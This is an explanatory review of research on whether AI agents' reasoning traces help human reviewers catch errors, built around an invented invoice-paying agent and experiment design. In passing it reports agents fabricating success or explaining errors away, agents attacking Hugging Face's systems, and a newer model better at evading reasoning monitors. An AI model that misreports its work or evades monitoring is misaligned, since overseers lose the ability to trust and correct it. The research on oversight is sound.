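# Do reasoning traces help people review AI agents' work? Experiments on review time, confidence and error detection

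## The reviewer's task and what an agent's audit trail contains

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little human help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as an AI system that plans and acts by itself towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. The definition excludes programs that only complete a programmer's line of code. An agent's tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a file system, a mailbox or a payment service.

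Agents make mistakes, so a reviewer often has to judge their work before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may well have been doing something else while the agent ran, but has the finished work and the audit trail, which is the stored record of the run. In many products, that record now includes text in which the model sets out its reasoning. It seems natural to expect this text to help reviewers. Experimenters can test this by providing the text for some runs and withholding it for others, then comparing how long the reviews take, how confident the reviewers are and how many errors they find.

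### Action log and reasoning trace

The action log is the part of an audit trail that lists what the agent did: the tools it called, the files it read, the messages it sent and the results that came back. The reasoning trace is the text the model writes before or between those actions, setting out steps towards them. If ordinary software writes the log, an entry for a file is evidence that the agent opened it. The model writes the reasoning trace itself, so the trace may not reflect what actually led to an action. The extent to which it does is called its faithfulness.

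Real products do not clearly separate action logs from reasoning traces. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent works in a web browser. Its screen shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, a final answer and a series of screenshots. The researchers call all of this a "trace". Under stricter definitions, it combines an action log, a reasoning trace and trace summaries, which are shortened versions of the reasoning, usually written by a model.

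The mixture makes it hard to test the reasoning alone, and a log made of descriptions can also be wrong. One of the twelve people in their first study had the agent order a pizza, and added garlic puffs and fries to the request. The log listed three items as added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. For a clean experiment, the log should come directly from the tool calls and their results.

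The invented run below illustrates the difference. In it, an agent pays suppliers' invoices for a fictional company.

| Step | Action log | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened invoice from paper supplier: €4,180 | The invoice is due on Friday. I need the purchase order to check the amount. |
| 2 | Read purchase order: €3,800 | The invoice is €380 higher. The supplier's contract allows a 10% delivery surcharge, which accounts for the difference. |
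| 3 | Compared bank account with supplier register: match | This is the supplier's usual account, so the payment can go ahead. |
| 4 | Paid €4,180 | The invoice is settled. |

Suppose the contract allows no surcharge. The agent never opened the contract, so the log has no entry for that step. A reviewer with only the log sees two different amounts and no explanation, while a reviewer who also has the trace sees a plausible explanation for the difference. The second reviewer may look for the step in which the agent read the contract, find none and reject the payment, or may accept the explanation.

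### How developers review agents' work

Which of these is more likely depends partly on how people review in practice, and the evidence on that comes mostly from interviews. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all used agents for work several times a week, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the run, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the output afterwards, which came up most.

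To review the agent's work afterwards, developers went through the changed code file by file, ran tests, or asked a second model to judge the output. They checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Developers repeatedly complained that code written by someone else takes longer to understand, and that they had to recheck all the code after each correction because the agent might have changed other parts too.

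Reasoning traces got little attention. Most of these developers never looked at them while the agent was working, and the few who did skimmed. One said of the agent's steps, "I don't read through every single thing it does", and judged by the plan and the end result. Another did use the reasoning in review, comparing each piece of it with the work that followed and concluding that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". By that test the invoice payment passes, because the agent paid exactly the amount that its reasoning supported. A third developer reckoned that the agent was wrong about its own reasons some 10% of the time, and just as confident then as otherwise. (This is one person's impression. Nobody measured it.)

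The researchers identify four shortcuts that developers took. Developers assumed that the agent had done what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed the tests. They relied on a quick look to reveal problems, and they tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar territory, such as a programming library they had never used. Relying on the plan and relying on a quick look both bear directly on reasoning text, since a reviewer who skims an explanation and finds nothing wrong may check no further.

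These findings rest on what experienced users said they do, and 12 of those users worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer. They also gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they could skip so much. The interviews cannot show how many errors they missed. The interviews do suggest that some reviewers will not read a reasoning trace shown on the screen, so an experiment that shows one measures the effect of making it available.

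### Trails too long to read

Small tasks leave short trails, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers much longer ones. Two investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examined a July 2026 incident in which agents running at OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and unedited reasoning of a single agent's run. These transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

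The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not read everything, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits. The analysis agents searched the transcripts for patterns and selected a small number of excerpts for people to inspect. The transcripts lacked even the times of individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked the method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

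Checking the analysis was even harder. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and individual messages or pieces of reasoning meant little without a lot of surrounding context. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for an early figure, and another reported differences it had made up between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Human readers of a reasoning trace might do something similar, although nobody tested them here.

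Experimenters can't ask people to read audit trails this long. They have to use runs that participants can review in one session, so their results apply to trails of about that length. Reviewers of longer trails depend on a selection or summary made by another person or a model, and whether that helps has to be tested separately.

### The invoice experiment

In the invented company's test, each reviewer judges 16 runs of the payment agent. The experimenters have planted an error (a seeded error) in 8 of them, so they know the right verdict on every run. The reviewers know only that some runs may be faulty. They see the action log alone for 8 runs, and both the log and the reasoning trace for the other 8. Each set contains 4 faulty runs and 4 correct ones. Reviewers mark each run as correct or faulty and rate their confidence, and the software records how long they take.

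Reviewers who don't see the reasoning trace still have the full list of the agent's actions. The trace can therefore help only through what it adds to a record that already contains most of the evidence, which is a harder test than comparing an explanation with no information.

It is not obvious whether traces will raise or lower review time, confidence or error detection. A trace can help a reviewer catch an error by revealing a choice that the log doesn't show. If two invoices carry the same number and the agent writes that it will assume the second is a reminder, the reviewer knows to check that assumption. The surcharge in the table has the opposite effect, making a reader who takes it at face value less likely to catch the error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this second pattern when they asked twelve people to judge finished runs. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often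 explained that the agent's process had looked "reasonable", and one added that they might have approached the task in a similar way. The study compared several ways of displaying an agent's work, with the full record available alongside each, so it doesn't show whether the same people would have caught more errors with the reasoning hidden.

A reasoning trace can lengthen or shorten a review. At 200 words a minute, reading a 600-word trace adds three minutes to a run, or 24 minutes over eight runs. But a trace that directs the reviewer to the doubtful step could save more time than it takes to read, particularly when the log is long. A shorter review time is also ambiguous alone, because the reviewer may have found the error sooner or may have stopped looking sooner because the trace's account seemed complete.

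A reasoning trace could raise a reviewer's confidence by providing reasons for a verdict, or lower it if it shows that the agent guessed. Higher confidence is useful only if the verdicts also improve. Otherwise, reviewers are surer of the same mistakes, and the company would probably have been better off leaving the trace out.

### An earlier result with a transparent model

The worry that explanations can make people worse at spotting errors predates language-model agents. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The 2021 version reports four experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 3,800 participants in total.

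The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some participants saw those amounts (the "clear" model). Others saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price (the "black box"). The model made the same predictions either way, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

The model valued every bathroom at $350,000, however few bedrooms the apartment had. To exploit this weakness, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced at about $1.5 million. A participant who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a much lower price. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those with the clear model stayed closer to the inflated price than those with the black box (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices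 scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment showed a significant difference in how far people moved away from the model's price.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw any model, and this time those with the clear model corrected the mistake about as well as the rest. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the extra numbers had kept people from noticing the strange layout, and that looking at the apartment first prevented this. So in the fourth experiment, with 800 people and two made-up apartments, half the participants got a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, the clear model again made people worse at correcting the price for both apartments. With the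 message, the gap disappeared for one apartment (p = 0.996), but the result for the other was less clear (p = 0.10).

Information overload could explain these results, but the fourth experiment does not establish that it does, because a message naming the anomaly would help people notice it regardless of why they had missed it before.

Participants' stated confidence was a poor guide to how closely they followed a model's predictions. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale for a clear model with two features than for a black box with eight, yet they followed the two equally closely. In the second experiment, the confidence ratings did not differ significantly.

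Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments differ from agent review in several ways. The participants were laypeople working online for a small flat fee. They adjusted a price, whereas an invoice reviewer accepts or rejects a payment, and they saw a handful of coefficients instead of paragraphs of prose. But those coefficients accurately described how the model reached its price, which a reasoning trace may not do, and in three of four experiments, participants who could see them were still worse at correcting a large mistake.

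## Choosing what reviewers see

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could attribute their apartment results to the display because the model predicted the same prices in both conditions. An experiment on agents' reasoning needs the same control, which is harder to achieve with an audit trail because more of its parts can vary.

### Four displays

Experimenters can choose among four displays. The right-hand column shows what each would contain for the invoice run.

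| Display | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Output only | The payment of €4,180 to the paper supplier |
| Log | The payment and the list of the agent's actions |
| Full trace | The payment, the list of actions and everything the model wrote between them |
| Summary | The payment, the list of actions and a sentence or two of reasoning, such as "A delivery surcharge explains the higher amount" |

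Only a comparison of the full-trace display with the log display isolates the effect of the trace, because the two differ in nothing else. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors with the output alone, 60% with the log and 60% with the full trace. An experimenter who compared the full trace with the output alone would attribute a 20-point gain to the reasoning when it came entirely from the log. If the experimenter compared the full trace with the summary, equal results could mean that both help or that neither does, because both displays contain reasoning.

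The output-only display is still useful for measuring how much the log helps reviewers. But each additional display leaves fewer reviews for the others, so the invented company uses only the log and the full trace. The company also lets reviewers consult the same documents in both conditions. If only reviewers with the trace could open the supplier's contract, the contract might explain their better results.

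OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that, for automated monitors, monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. This may not hold for human reviewers, since a person with 16 invoices to check may not read every word as a program does. The experiments on people below mostly make other comparisons.

### The same run behind every display

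If the runs with traces come from one model and the runs without them from another, reviewers may do better in one condition because that model's mistakes are easier to spot. The experiment by Fernandes and colleagues has this problem because its full-trace condition used a different model. The best remedy is to record each run once and then show or hide the reasoning, so that one reviewer judges the agent's payment of the paper supplier's invoice with the trace and another judges the same payment without it.

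Using one model throughout is a weaker safeguard, because a change in the prompt can still change the work. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 write reasoning for the same problems in six formats, each with its own prompt. They kept only problems that GPT-5 got right in all six formats, so every condition shared the same correct answers. The texts still differed in length, wording and detail.

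The 50 participants came from courses at the researchers' university. In the error-detection task, each participant judged all six formats for a single problem, in random order, and some versions contained a planted error. The two formats that matter most here are plain chain-of-thought, in which the model works through the problem step by step, and Plan-and-Solve, in which it writes a plan and then carries it out.

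| | Plain chain-of-thought | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces that participants flagged | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Right step chosen, among those who chose a step | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Correct traces that participants flagged | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Votes for most helpful format overall | 11 of 50 | 13 of 50 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain ones better. The counts only partly support this. Participants noticed errors equally often in the two formats, though this hit rate, which the researchers call "sensitivity", counts "I cannot determine" as flagging an error. The formats differed by three false alarms, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.42 for that difference. Plan-and-Solve was the most preferred format by two votes.

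The difference in locating errors is much larger. Even counting everyone who saw a faulty trace, participants identified the faulty step 21 times out of 24 with plain chain-of-thought and 12 times out of 24 with Plan-and-Solve (p = 0.004 by Fisher's test on the published percentages). But those responses cover only six planted errors in each format, because in one of the three problem sets, the factual questions of HotPotQA, the researchers planted errors only in two other formats. One or two errors that were hard to locate could account for much of the gap, and the test does not allow for that.

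The HotPotQA restriction affects both plain chain-of-thought and Plan-and-Solve, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them. Least-to-Most, a format that splits the problem into smaller questions, had the highest false-alarm rate, 20.8%, but on a different mix of problems, which makes it harder to compare with the other two.

Participants could also compare six versions of one solution and look for the odd one out, which someone reviewing a single agent run can't do. This may be one reason hit rates were above 90% in every format. Participants flagged 25 of 26 faulty versions even when GPT-5 had answered directly, without a prompt to reason. But those direct answers also contained steps, so the experiment compares ways of writing reasoning and doesn't compare showing it with hiding it.

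### Whether the answer comes first

A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but a product can display them in either order. Reviewers who see the answer first may read the reasoning as support for an answer they have already accepted. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary and user reviews of a product, in one order or the other. Their opinions moved further toward what they had read when the summary came first (a coefficient of 0.250 for attitudes and 0.221 for intention to buy, both p < 0.001). In an exploratory analysis, most of this effect came from the summary, since the user reviews had about the same influence in either position. The experiment shows that order can sway readers, but not that it makes them less accurate, because opinions about products have no right answer.

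The simplest remedy is to show reviewers the materials in the same order every time. The invented company shows the payment first and the log second in both conditions, with the trace last where there is one. Experimenters who want to know whether order matters can randomise it as a separate factor.

A stricter remedy is to show reviewers the material in stages and ask for a judgment after each. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% at both stages. When it was correct, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The explanation seems to have added little once people knew the prediction, but the sample was small and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

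Asking for an early verdict can change how people use the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which some participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation. Those participants relied on the AI to a more appropriate degree, but were no better at recognising when it was likely to outperform them. A staged experiment might therefore understate the harm a misleading trace does to reviewers who see everything at once.

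*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 752 people acted as hiring managers. They saw a candidate's ratings for education and experience, decided whether to hire, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. They received a small payment for every correct decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no reasoning from the AI, brief reasoning with one argument, or extensive reasoning with three.

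After 20 candidates, participants also received a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI did not have. This gave them a good reason to overrule the AI on the next 20 candidates, but participants who saw reasoning did so less often. Final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time with no reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the extensive one (p < 0.001 for each against none).

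The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning led people to use less of their own knowledge. That may be right, but reasoning had also made participants slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when the AI was the better judge, so they had less room to improve. The agreement rates are more direct evidence that people deferred too much to the AI.

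An invoice reviewer may be in the same position as these hiring managers, for example if a colleague has mentioned that the paper supplier recently dropped its surcharge. But Chen and colleagues only compared an answer alone with an answer and some reasoning. The hiring AI took no actions, so there was no log, which might have given participants other reasons to disagree.

### Extra length

The length of a trace may slow reviewers down or make them more trusting, regardless of its content. Chen and colleagues equalised the wait, but not the amount of text, by showing participants without reasoning a spinner for as long as the brief version took to appear. The extensive version produced about as much agreement as the brief one, so additional arguments made little difference in that task. The experiment doesn't establish whether a paragraph with no argument would have had the same effect.

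Experimenters can test this by adding a condition in which reviewers see uninformative text of the same length as the trace. For the invoice run, the text could restate the log: "I have now opened the invoice from the paper supplier. Next, I will read the purchase order." A few pilot readers should check that the text adds nothing to the log. If the text slows or reassures reviewers as much as the real trace does, the reasoning in the trace probably isn't causing that effect.

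The condition with uninformative text is for researchers who want to know why a trace has an effect. A company that only has to decide whether to show traces can skip it and compare showing traces with showing the log alone, because the extra length is part of any real trace.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) compared ordinary chain-of-thought with a redesigned version in which every step included the facts needed to check it, with labels and clickable links between steps. Length was a particular problem for the redesigned version. With the model used in the experiment, its answers averaged 1,089 tokens, about three times the ordinary average of 345, though some of the extra tokens were formatting code.

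Each of the 80 participants in the analysis checked four solutions to maths problems, two of them wrong. On seven-point scales, the 37 who had the redesigned version gave it an average of 6.09 for ease of use and 5.83 for usefulness, while the other 43 gave the ordinary version 5.69 and 5.43. Both differences were significant in one-sided tests, but trust hardly differed between the groups.

The redesigned version got better ratings but did not lead to better judgements. Participants classified 62% of solutions correctly with it and 68% with the ordinary version, but the difference was not significant. Someone who accepted every solution would have scored 50%. Only 13 of the 37 people with the redesigned version recognised at least one of the two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning. That gap is suggestive, but a simple chi-squared test gives p = 0.06. Schröppel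 suggests that the length of the new version may have cancelled out its benefits. The experiment can't confirm this because no condition varied length alone. It also can't show whether either version is better than no reasoning, because both groups saw reasoning.

### Traces that nobody opens

Many products hide the reasoning behind a button, and some reviewers never press it. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed ignored the reasoning while their agents worked. By contrast, in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users of reasoning models said they reviewed traces "sometimes" or "often". The researchers had sought out experienced users for a tool that finds errors in traces, so these nine were probably more interested in traces than most users. Both findings are self-reported. An experiment can measure use more reliably by logging each time a reviewer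 opens a trace and how long it stays open.

The main analysis should compare all the reviews assigned to the full-trace display with all those assigned to the log display, whether or not anyone opened the trace. Random assignment makes those two groups comparable. Comparing the reviews in which people opened the trace with those in which they didn't can be badly misleading, because reviewers might open traces mainly when a run confuses them. They would then make more mistakes on the runs with opened traces, even if the traces helped.

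When reviewers can choose whether to open a trace, the experiment measures the effect of making it available, which will be smaller than the effect of reading it. If reviewers open 40% of traces and an opened trace raises the hit rate by 10 points, the average gain is 4 points. Dividing 4 by 0.4 recovers the 10-point effect if unopened traces have no effect. They may have one, because a button marked "Show reasoning" could reassure a reviewer who never clicks it.

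Chen and colleagues displayed the reasoning word by word to get people to read it. But the text appeared at 20 words a second, six times as fast as someone reads at 200 words a minute, so participants could easily have waited for the end and skipped most of it.

Excluding people for what they do during the task can also undo the benefit of random assignment. Schröppel recruited 122 people and removed 42 for failing attention checks or repeatedly copying text from the problems or the AI's answers. If one version of the reasoning led more people to copy, the remaining groups may have differed in ways other than the version they saw.

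### Raw traces and summaries

Raw traces can be unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate reasoning that accompanied answers to questions about short lists of facts. One group of 25 saw raw traces from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes at length before it answers. A second group saw summaries of those traces in under 100 words, a third saw explanations a model wrote afterwards, and the fourth saw short traces an algorithm built from the relevant facts.

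Readers rated raw traces the least interpretable. On a five-point scale for whether they could follow each step without confusion, raw traces scored 3.46, compared with 4.28 for explanations, 4.54 for summaries and 4.84 for the algorithm's traces. (The researchers label these figures medians, but they look like averages.) Readers also found raw traces more frustrating than summaries (4.58 vs. 2.04). They rated raw traces as more mentally demanding too (4.65 vs. 2.87), but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

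Participants in this experiment didn't have to find errors, and the researchers kept only R1 traces that led to correct answers. The ratings are a good reason to test the summary display, but they don't show that reviewers would catch more errors with it. Lim and colleagues' participants, after all, said Least-to-Most made errors easiest to locate, but located slightly more with plain chain-of-thought.

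A summary may be easy to read because it leaves out the agent's doubts. Suppose the invoice agent writes, "I can't find the contract, but a 10% surcharge is common, so I'll assume it applies." The summary "A delivery surcharge explains the higher amount" is shorter and clearer, but it omits what should worry a reviewer, that the agent couldn't find the contract and assumed the surcharge applied.

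Chen and colleagues processed the reasoning in their experiment in a similar way. They had a model rewrite raw reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons that supported the final decision. For the brief one, they ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Both versions are therefore closer to trace summaries than to full traces, and people might have deferred less to the original text with its hesitations left in. Experimenters who test summaries should publish the instructions that produced them.

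### Faithfulness

A faithful trace, one that reflects what actually produced the output, can help or mislead reviewers, and so can an unfaithful one.

A trace can help or mislead a reviewer whether or not it is faithful. If the invoice agent paid because it wrongly inferred a surcharge, its trace is faithful but misleads any reviewer who accepts the surcharge as fact. A faithful trace helps when it exposes a bad reason, for example that the agent used last month's exchange rate because today's would not load. Now suppose the agent paid only because the invoice resembled earlier ones, and the surcharge in its trace played no part in the decision. This unfaithful trace could still help if it prompts a reviewer to check the contract and find no surcharge, but a reviewer who believes it will approve a bad payment.

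An experiment can measure whether traces help reviewers without first establishing whether the traces are faithful, because reviewers have to judge the payment, and an accurate account of why the agent made it is only one kind of clue.

Missing steps may be especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read flawed chains of reasoning, and those who trusted or agreed with the model more tended to detect fewer errors. People missed the error and showed high trust or agreement in 27.5% of trials where the flaw was an omission, compared with 14.5% where it was a contradiction. The invoice agent's failure to open the contract is such an omission.

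Readers can also misunderstand how a model used its own text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from traces on simple maths problems and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one. Eighty people then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates, across 50 questions. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

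In one example, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which few people would pick as the key to a calculation. The test is demanding, and a reviewer can spot a wrong amount without passing it. Changing one sentence also may not change the final answer. Still, the result suggests that the most sensible-looking reason in a trace may not be the one that drove the agent's action.

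Reasoning traces can still help investigators. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) quotes him as writing that the lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hindered the investigation. This is expert testimony rather than a comparison of reviewers with and without traces.

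The usefulness of traces may also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade automated monitors, so we can infer little from it about how well people would review an ordinary invoice. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. The Russian business outlet Инк describes OpenAI research in which newer models increasingly solved hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps.

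A reviewer can't check a step that the model never wrote down, so a benefit found with one model's traces may be smaller with a later model's traces. Experimenters should report the exact model and version, and repeat the comparison when the agent changes.

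## Seeding errors into agent runs

To calculate a hit rate, experimenters must know which runs are faulty. If they used runs with natural errors, someone would first have to find those errors, and any run whose error nobody noticed would count as correct. Seeding avoids this problem because the experimenters add the error themselves. They verify that a run is correct, plant one error in it, carry its consequences through the rest of the run, ask other people to check the result, and pilot it to see how hard the error is to find.

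### From a correct run to a faulty one

An agent's claim of success is not enough to verify a run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents, using automatic tests to decide whether each had succeeded. In 26% of the 1,184 failed runs, the agent fabricated its success. Of the successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent later repaired. A reviewer who flags a run because of a repaired error has read carefully but reached the wrong verdict. So experimenters should decide in advance whether "correct" means that the result is right or that every step is, and tell the reviewers. The invented company, for example, judges only the result, which is the payment.

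Suppose the agent in the original run read the paper supplier's contract, found no delivery surcharge, paid the €3,800 on the purchase order and wrote to the supplier about the other €380. To plant an error, the experimenters delete the step where the agent read the contract and have it assume a 10% surcharge instead.

Choosing the error by a fixed procedure helps stop experimenters from drifting towards errors they expect the trace to reveal. *Critical or Compliant?* used a model to score each sentence in a correct chain of reasoning by how much the conclusion depended on it. The study then deleted an important sentence, reversed its claim, or added a plausible detail that nothing in the source supported, changing as little else as possible. If a model found that the intended error was missing or that the edit had introduced another, the study tried a different edit.

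After the edit, the rest of the invoice run no longer makes sense. The experimenter must change the payment to €4,180, lower any later account balance by €380, and delete the letter to the supplier, which would reveal the error. Some material is hard to edit this way. Lim and colleagues left most formats of their factual questions without errors because they couldn't edit them cleanly without changing the source passages.

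Experimenters can also restart the agent from the edited step and record what it does next, so that the later steps follow from the error and are in the agent's own style. If the agent repairs the error, the experimenters have to discard the run. This does little harm, because errors that an agent repairs don't reach a reviewer in real work either.

The people who check the seeding should not know which runs contain a planted error. They need the agent's instructions and all the documents, and they should list every error they find. For *Critical or Compliant?*, two people checked a sample of 120 altered chains and found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended one in 3.3%. Unintended errors matter because a reviewer may flag a run for a reason the experimenters don't know about.

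The wording of the question given to checkers can greatly affect how many errors they find, at least when the checker is a model. In the same study, a model that got only a general question about errors found 31% of omissions. With definitions of the three kinds of error, it found 79%. It wrongly flagged 20% of clean chains in both cases. When the researchers also told it to look for missing premises, it found 90% of omissions but flagged half the clean chains. For the invoice runs, a checklist is probably safer than a general question. Checkers would record whether the agent read the contract, compared the amounts and matched the bank account.

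Checkers should also confirm that reviewers could find the error without the trace. If the evidence appears only in the trace, reviewers in the log condition have to guess, and the experiment's design favours the trace. Reviewers also need to know what the agent was supposed to do. Zhao and colleagues had a model monitor runs for failures. It detected only 3% of failures caused by an ignored requirement when given just the task's name, and 22% when given the requirements.

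Finally, a few people who won't take part in the main experiment should review the runs to check how often the errors are caught. Hit rates as high as those in Lim and colleagues' experiment would leave little room to measure a benefit. If reviewers already catch 95% of errors with the log alone, a trace can add at most 5 percentage points. Errors that almost nobody catches leave little room to measure harm. A hit rate of roughly 40% to 70% with the log alone leaves room to measure both.

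A small pilot gives only a rough idea of difficulty. If people catch an error half the time, then in about a third of ten-person pilots, either three or fewer reviewers will catch it or seven or more will. Experimenters should therefore remove only errors that nearly everyone or nearly no one catches. They should also select errors using only the results from the log display, because keeping the errors on which traces helped in the pilot would bias the experiment toward finding that traces help.

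The correct original of each run is worth keeping so that experimenters can show some reviewers the faulty version and others the correct one, as Lim and colleagues did. That way, a run's length or subject affects reviews of both versions. No reviewer should see both, because the difference would reveal the error.

### Faulty work and faulty reasoning

The company plants errors in the agent's work rather than in its reasoning text. Either can contain an error when the other doesn't. For example, the agent might write that an invoice is due on Thursday when it is due on Friday, but still pay the right amount on time. It could also reason correctly throughout and then enter the wrong account number.

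*Critical or Compliant?* recruited 800 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each saw only one item, so nobody could learn what planted errors looked like. The item consisted of a picture and short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

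The researchers paired each kind of error with verdicts that matched the labels in a collection of moral scenarios and with verdicts that contradicted them. The table shows the share of participants who reported an error in the reasoning.

| Reasoning | All participants | Correct verdict | Incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
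| Hallucination (an invented detail) | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Omissions were much harder to notice than the other errors, such as contradictions and invented details, because a reader can notice an omission only by knowing what should have been there. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

The results for clean reasoning are the most useful for designing an agent experiment. Participants flagged it 4% of the time when the verdict was correct and 27% when it was incorrect, although two people had checked that the reasoning was clean in both cases. Participants seem to have treated a verdict they rejected as an error in the reasoning. This is understandable, since something must have gone wrong on the way to a bad conclusion, but a question about the reasoning then partly measures opinions about the answer. Researchers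 using the invented company should ask participants whether the payment is correct, and ask any question about the reasoning separately.

Participants also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded more confident: 50.4% of the time with hedges such as "might", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with phrases such as "without doubt". The researchers interpret this as weaker error detection, but the figures seem to include reasoning without errors. The three rates average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning in the table, whereas the three flawed kinds average 58%. Part of the drop could therefore be a drop in false alarms. Either way, experimenters who rewrite a trace by hand should keep its tone the same, or reviewers may react to the tone instead of the error.

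The study gives an overall figure of 27.5% for omissions that people missed while showing high trust or agreement. Its appendix splits this measure by verdict, with 42% for correct verdicts and 35% for incorrect ones, which cannot average to 27.5%. Omissions come out worst in both sets of figures, but the size of the problem is uncertain.

Every participant saw reasoning, so the study can't show the effect of showing it. People who saw only the picture and the verdict might have rejected more or fewer of the bad verdicts.

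### Where the evidence lies

A trace should help reviewers catch some errors and hinder them with others, depending on where they can find the evidence. The table sorts seeded errors by the location of that evidence, with examples from the invoice agent's work. The last column gives predictions that nobody has yet tested on agent runs.

| Evidence | Example | Likely effect of the trace on the hit rate |
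|---|---|---|
| Log only | The log lists an earlier payment of the same invoice, which the agent never mentions | None, or a small drop if the trace distracts from the log |
| Trace only | The agent writes that the invoice gives no currency and that it will assume euros, but the supplier charges in Swiss francs | A large rise |
| Log and trace | The bank account differs from the register, and the agent mentions this but pays anyway | A small rise, because reviewers have two chances to notice |
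| Log, but the trace explains it away | The invoice is higher than the purchase order, and the agent attributes the difference to a surcharge | A drop |

In the currency example, reviewers without the trace can still find the problem by opening the supplier's contract, but the log gives them no reason to. The surcharge prediction is the least certain, because the trace may also lead a suspicious reviewer to check the contract.

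Agents sometimes explain errors away in runs that experimenters haven't altered. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to create a shared folder in a particular place. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, but got a "not found" error because sudo was not installed. The agent wrote that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else. The log shows reviewers the "not found" error, but the agent's text also gives them a believable reason for the wrong location.

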